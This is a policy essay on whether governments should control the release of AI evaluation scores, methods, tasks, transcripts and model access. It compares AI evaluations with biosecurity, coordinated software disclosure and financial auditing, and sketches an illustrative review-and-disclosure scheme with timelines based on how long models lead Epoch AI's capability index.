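1. Governments are right to control research samples, personal data and dangerous methods through licences, controlled access and review, because releasing them can do serious harm that nobody can undo.
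2. Releasing the data from an AI evaluation carries similar risks.
3. Things that carry similar risks should have similar controls.

If all three premises are true, governments should license, restrict or review AI evaluation data too.

The first premise is true of some controls but not others. It is closer to true of a ministry asking where blood samples are being sent than of China's review of papers on the origin of Covid-19. The third premise is reasonable as long as "risks" includes the risk that someone will abuse the control. The second premise causes most of the difficulty, because an evaluation involves a score, a method, task texts, transcripts and access to a model, which have little in common except that they belong to the same test.

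### What leaks, and who gets hurt

Nobody can recall a score, a task text or a transcript once other people have it, whereas a laboratory can return an unused blood sample. In an AI evaluation, only access to a closed model can be withdrawn. An export licence therefore suits most evaluation data poorly, and model access is more like access to a secure research environment.

A leak of hospital records harms the patients, whereas a leaked evaluation transcript could contain working instructions for enhancing a virus, which could harm anyone. Leaked tasks and scores mostly harm the evaluator and the developer, though a criminal may also use a score to choose which model to try. The task force that Hurel and colleagues ran rated evaluation data and results among the least risky things to share with an evaluator, along with ordinary questioning of the model. It also warned that results can reveal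 known weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Its rating covers detailed findings as well as scores, so a score alone is probably even less risky.

The older controls may already apply directly to some transcripts. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting dangerous AI abilities, someone who prompts a model into producing nuclear secrets could face penalties under the Atomic Energy Act for receiving them. The government relied on the same Act in the hydrogen bomb case, but whether it applies to a model's answers is an open legal question.

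Disclosure can also protect people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers could have found the knowledge themselves and can use it, and on whether a fix exists and people will adopt it. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help people protect themselves from nuclear weapons, but publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically.

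Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively judge AI research more dangerous to publish than software flaws, because misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They relied on people's trust in a familiar voice, which cannot be patched like a software flaw.

Their argument is about publishing research and models, but the same questions have different answers for different parts of an evaluation. They argue that publications most help people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For a transcript about enhancing a virus, that might mean a trained biologist with no experience of weapons work. Such a person would learn almost nothing about technique from a score, but a company that makes DNA to order would learn that it should screen its customers more carefully.

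Developers and scientists often reply that the knowledge is available anyway. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication gives attackers little help if they could do the work themselves. But they would ignore the argument that another research team will soon publish, since every team could say the same. They say researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do.

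### Developers who hold the evidence

A hospital's patient records are about its patients, and the hospital has a duty to them. A frontier AI developer holds the model, most of the technical information and a copy of the transcripts, all of which are evidence about the developer itself. When it refuses to share them, it may be protecting the public from misuse or itself from criticism, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The developer of an open-weight model can't withhold the model in this way.

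Some reviewers in the older fields, such as the staff who check tables at a statistics office, have no stake in the findings, but an AI developer reviewing a report on its own model has a large one. A government may also want to protect a favoured industry. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

This conflict of interest is most serious for the score. A developer has a strong reason to care whether the public learns that the model passed, but little reason to care how an evaluator words a question. Publishing the score also does less harm than publishing any other part of the evaluation. Copying pre-publication review from other fields would therefore give the developer or the government power over the result that least needs review.

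### Seven weeks in the lead

A finding about how H5N1 spreads stays useful for decades, but an AI evaluation soon loses some of its value because better models come out quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024, the first of 17 successors up to June 2026. Their median time in the lead was 49 days.

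Suppose an evaluator finishes a report on the day such a model comes out and has to submit it for review. If the review took 30 days, the public would get the report 19 days before the model lost its lead (49 − 30). If it took 90 days, the public would get the report 41 days after the model lost its lead (90 − 49), when the next leader was about to be overtaken as well.

Of the 17 models, only OpenAI's o1 (98 days) and o1-mini (96 days) are known to have led for more than 90 days. GPT-5.5 Pro was still in the lead when the data ended. Even a 30-day review would sometimes be too slow. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead in late March 2025 and lost it to o3, which Epoch AI dates to 16 April. The lead has changed again since June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra at the top in September.

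Controlled access to data can be even slower. The average wait for access at Britain's Office for National Statistics is 89 working days, or about 125 calendar days. No model since GPT-4 is known to have stayed in the lead that long.

Epoch's count somewhat overstates how often the lead changes. It includes every higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. If only clear differences counted, several leads would be moderately longer. It also includes cases where a company's new model overtakes its old one, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini.

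More importantly, people keep using a model after more capable ones appear, and a warning about it remains true. A late report cannot inform the decision about whether to release the model. The delay also uses up the period when few others have the same ability and defenders have the best chance to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls over time, so more people will be able to build one later.

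The starting date can matter more than the length of the review. A 30-day review that begins 30 days before release causes no delay. But if evaluators first get the model on release day and test it for 20 business days (28 calendar days), a 30-day review that then begins will end on day 58, nine days after a typical leader would have lost its place.

### Borrowing from software, finance and biology

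In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes after the vendor has had time to fix it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adapts this practice to AI. A "finder", such as an outside evaluator, would report a dangerous ability to the developer and to a coordinator, preferably a US government office. The coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", such as government agencies or companies that make DNA, before the public heard of them.

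In one imagined case, a developer discovers during training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, which checks the result, and the developer tightens its own security. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws that need patching. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

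The example is well chosen because software flaws are among the easiest dangers to fix. In the proposal's biological example, governments develop countermeasures only gradually. Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020, for a similar reason, against applying the habits of software security to AI. Their warning is mainly about publishing early, and the coordinator would keep a report private at first, so the warning and the proposal conflict less than they may seem to. But a rule of publishing after the fix could keep a biological finding secret indefinitely. The 2024 proposal also notes that the present system has no reporting deadlines and no clear way to settle disputes between a developer and a contracted evaluator over how serious a finding is.

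Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing, in which private firms examine a company's confidential records and publish a conclusion. They want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The state would have a smaller role than in the coordinator scheme, because Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise.

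The two schemes also serve different readers. The coordinator is meant to give defenders time to act before the public learns of the problem, while the auditor is meant to give customers, investors and insurers a conclusion about a company that they can rely on. A secret warning to a cybersecurity agency doesn't help an insurer decide whether to cover a hospital that uses the model.

The graded levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for biological training data would also work well for evaluations, because they allow different rules for a score and a recipe.

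There is also disagreement about who should be told first when evaluators find a dangerous ability. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require evaluators to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours. If only the developer is told, it can keep the problem quiet, so the 2024 proposal would also send the report to a coordinator. Charnock and colleagues concentrate on protecting the developer's secrets. They would borrow measures from audits in other industries, namely reading rooms, escorts and accounts that switch off automatically, and think such measures can probably contain the risks of deeper access.

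### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration, and no government has adopted it. An evaluator gives an unreleased, closed model 100 biology questions. The model gets 70 right, above the danger mark of 60 that the evaluator set in advance. Day 0 is the day the test ends. A government coordinator receives warnings, and a referee who works for neither the government nor the developer settles disputes.

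| Part | Who sees it, and when | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Developer and coordinator by day 1; the public on day 30, or at release if that is earlier | Evaluator | Developer or coordinator may ask the referee for up to 14 more days |
| Method | Developer by day 1; the public gets a summary with the score; vetted evaluators get the details after a fix or on day 90, whichever is earlier | Evaluator writes the summary; referee approves any cuts | Either side may ask a court to review the cuts |
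| Task texts | Other vetted evaluators, once they sign an agreement; the public when the test retires, if the tasks are harmless | Evaluator | A team that is refused may go to the referee |
| Transcripts | Developer and coordinator by day 1; approved researchers from day 30, in a secure environment | Access committee with published criteria | A second committee answers within ten working days |
| Model access | Evaluator for at least 20 business days before release; a second team repeats the test | A public authority | Developer may object to a team's security; an evaluator may contest an early cut-off |

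*The score.* This rule works like a duty to notify, so an official can't block the score by not replying. Anyone who wants a delay has to justify it, as film censors must under the *Freedman* ruling, and the referee must decide before the publication date. The referee could grant a delay if companies making DNA need two weeks to tighten their screening, but not because a product launch is coming up. The referee could postpone the score but not change it. The longest wait is 44 days, slightly shorter than the median lead of 49. In the United States, an enforceable delay would be a prior restraint, so a court would have to approve it quickly.

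The public summary states which version of the model the evaluator tested, whether it had safeguards and how many attempts it got. If the evaluator found a way round the safeguards, the details are withheld until the problem is fixed, as in software security. The delay is limited to 90 days so that an unfixable problem doesn't stay between the evaluator and the developer forever. The delay is tolerable here because few readers need those details to understand the result.

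A second team borrows the test questions under a contract like a material transfer agreement. It may use them to repeat the test and may publish its findings, but it must not pass the questions on. Because the developer doesn't get the marking scheme, outside biologists chosen by the referee check a random sample of questions for mistakes.

The transcripts go into a secure research environment, where a checker reviews any output before it is released. A researcher might report that 12 of the 70 correct answers included steps missing from textbooks, without releasing the steps themselves. A cautious checker may block too much, so a second committee hears appeals.

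A public authority would decide which evaluators get access to a model, much as the EU's new bodies will decide who may use hospital records. A developer then couldn't replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. The weights would stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluators' accounts would expire when the work ends. Having a second team test the model is worth the expense because a single test can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one.

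The referee is the weakest part of the design. Few people can judge both a virus protocol and an AI test, and many of them have worked for an AI developer or would like to. A waiting period between jobs would reduce these conflicts of interest but worsen the shortage of referees. Most of the design would have to be set up by law, since a developer has little reason to give up its veto voluntarily.

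### Suppression, insiders and borders

Critics of any such scheme can object that review becomes suppression. Once an office is allowed to delay a score for 14 days, officials will find reasons to do so, and legislators may extend the limit to 140 days in a tense year. This worry is plausible, since the US government withheld the whole text of its testing framework in 2026.

The design partly answers the objection by releasing the score if officials do nothing. The referee could also publish the number of requests for delay, who made them and how many succeeded. A minister could still telephone the evaluator, and a parliament could still repeal the rules. But some contracts already let developers review and block conclusions. A limited public power would be an improvement, provided the law also removed the developers' unlimited power.

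Another objection is that controlled access favours insiders. A university team in Nairobi may have excellent biologists but no vetted laboratory, and be passed over while a well-connected firm in San Francisco is invited. Hurel and colleagues cite a warning that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". An established evaluator may also be reluctant to criticise the methods its accreditation depends on.

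Publishing the score and a summary of the method lets outsiders criticise them. An accredited team could supervise new teams, as happens for beginners working with British statistics, and anyone could still test public models under a safe harbour. But only a small group would hold the transcripts, so outsiders would have to trust that group on the most dangerous material. The access committee could reduce that dependence by reserving places for applicants who have never worked with the developer.

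National rules could also divide the evidence between countries. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in every 1,000 attempts on average, and institutes in three countries each ask the question 1,000 times. Each has a 63 per cent chance of seeing the reply at least once (1 − 0.999^1000), and together they have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3000). If secrecy or export rules stop them from comparing results, each has a 37 per cent chance of missing the reply, even if another institute has found it.

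They could avoid this by sharing counts, such as "one dangerous reply in 1,000 attempts", and keeping the transcripts within their own borders. For that to work, they would have to ask comparable questions and count refusals the same way. Hurel and colleagues want governments to coordinate early, before each country settles on its own definition of adequate access. The 2024 coordinator scheme shows how a sensible national system can leave other countries out, since it gives US agencies early warning of a danger that a hospital abroad may also face.

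Sharing evaluation results is hardest when they reveal an ability that is useful to the state that discovers it. A government that learns that a model can break into a common type of server may prefer to use the flaw against a rival before telling an ally's testing institute. A common reporting format wouldn't change that preference, but scores from independent evaluators in several countries would make it harder for one government to keep the ability to itself.
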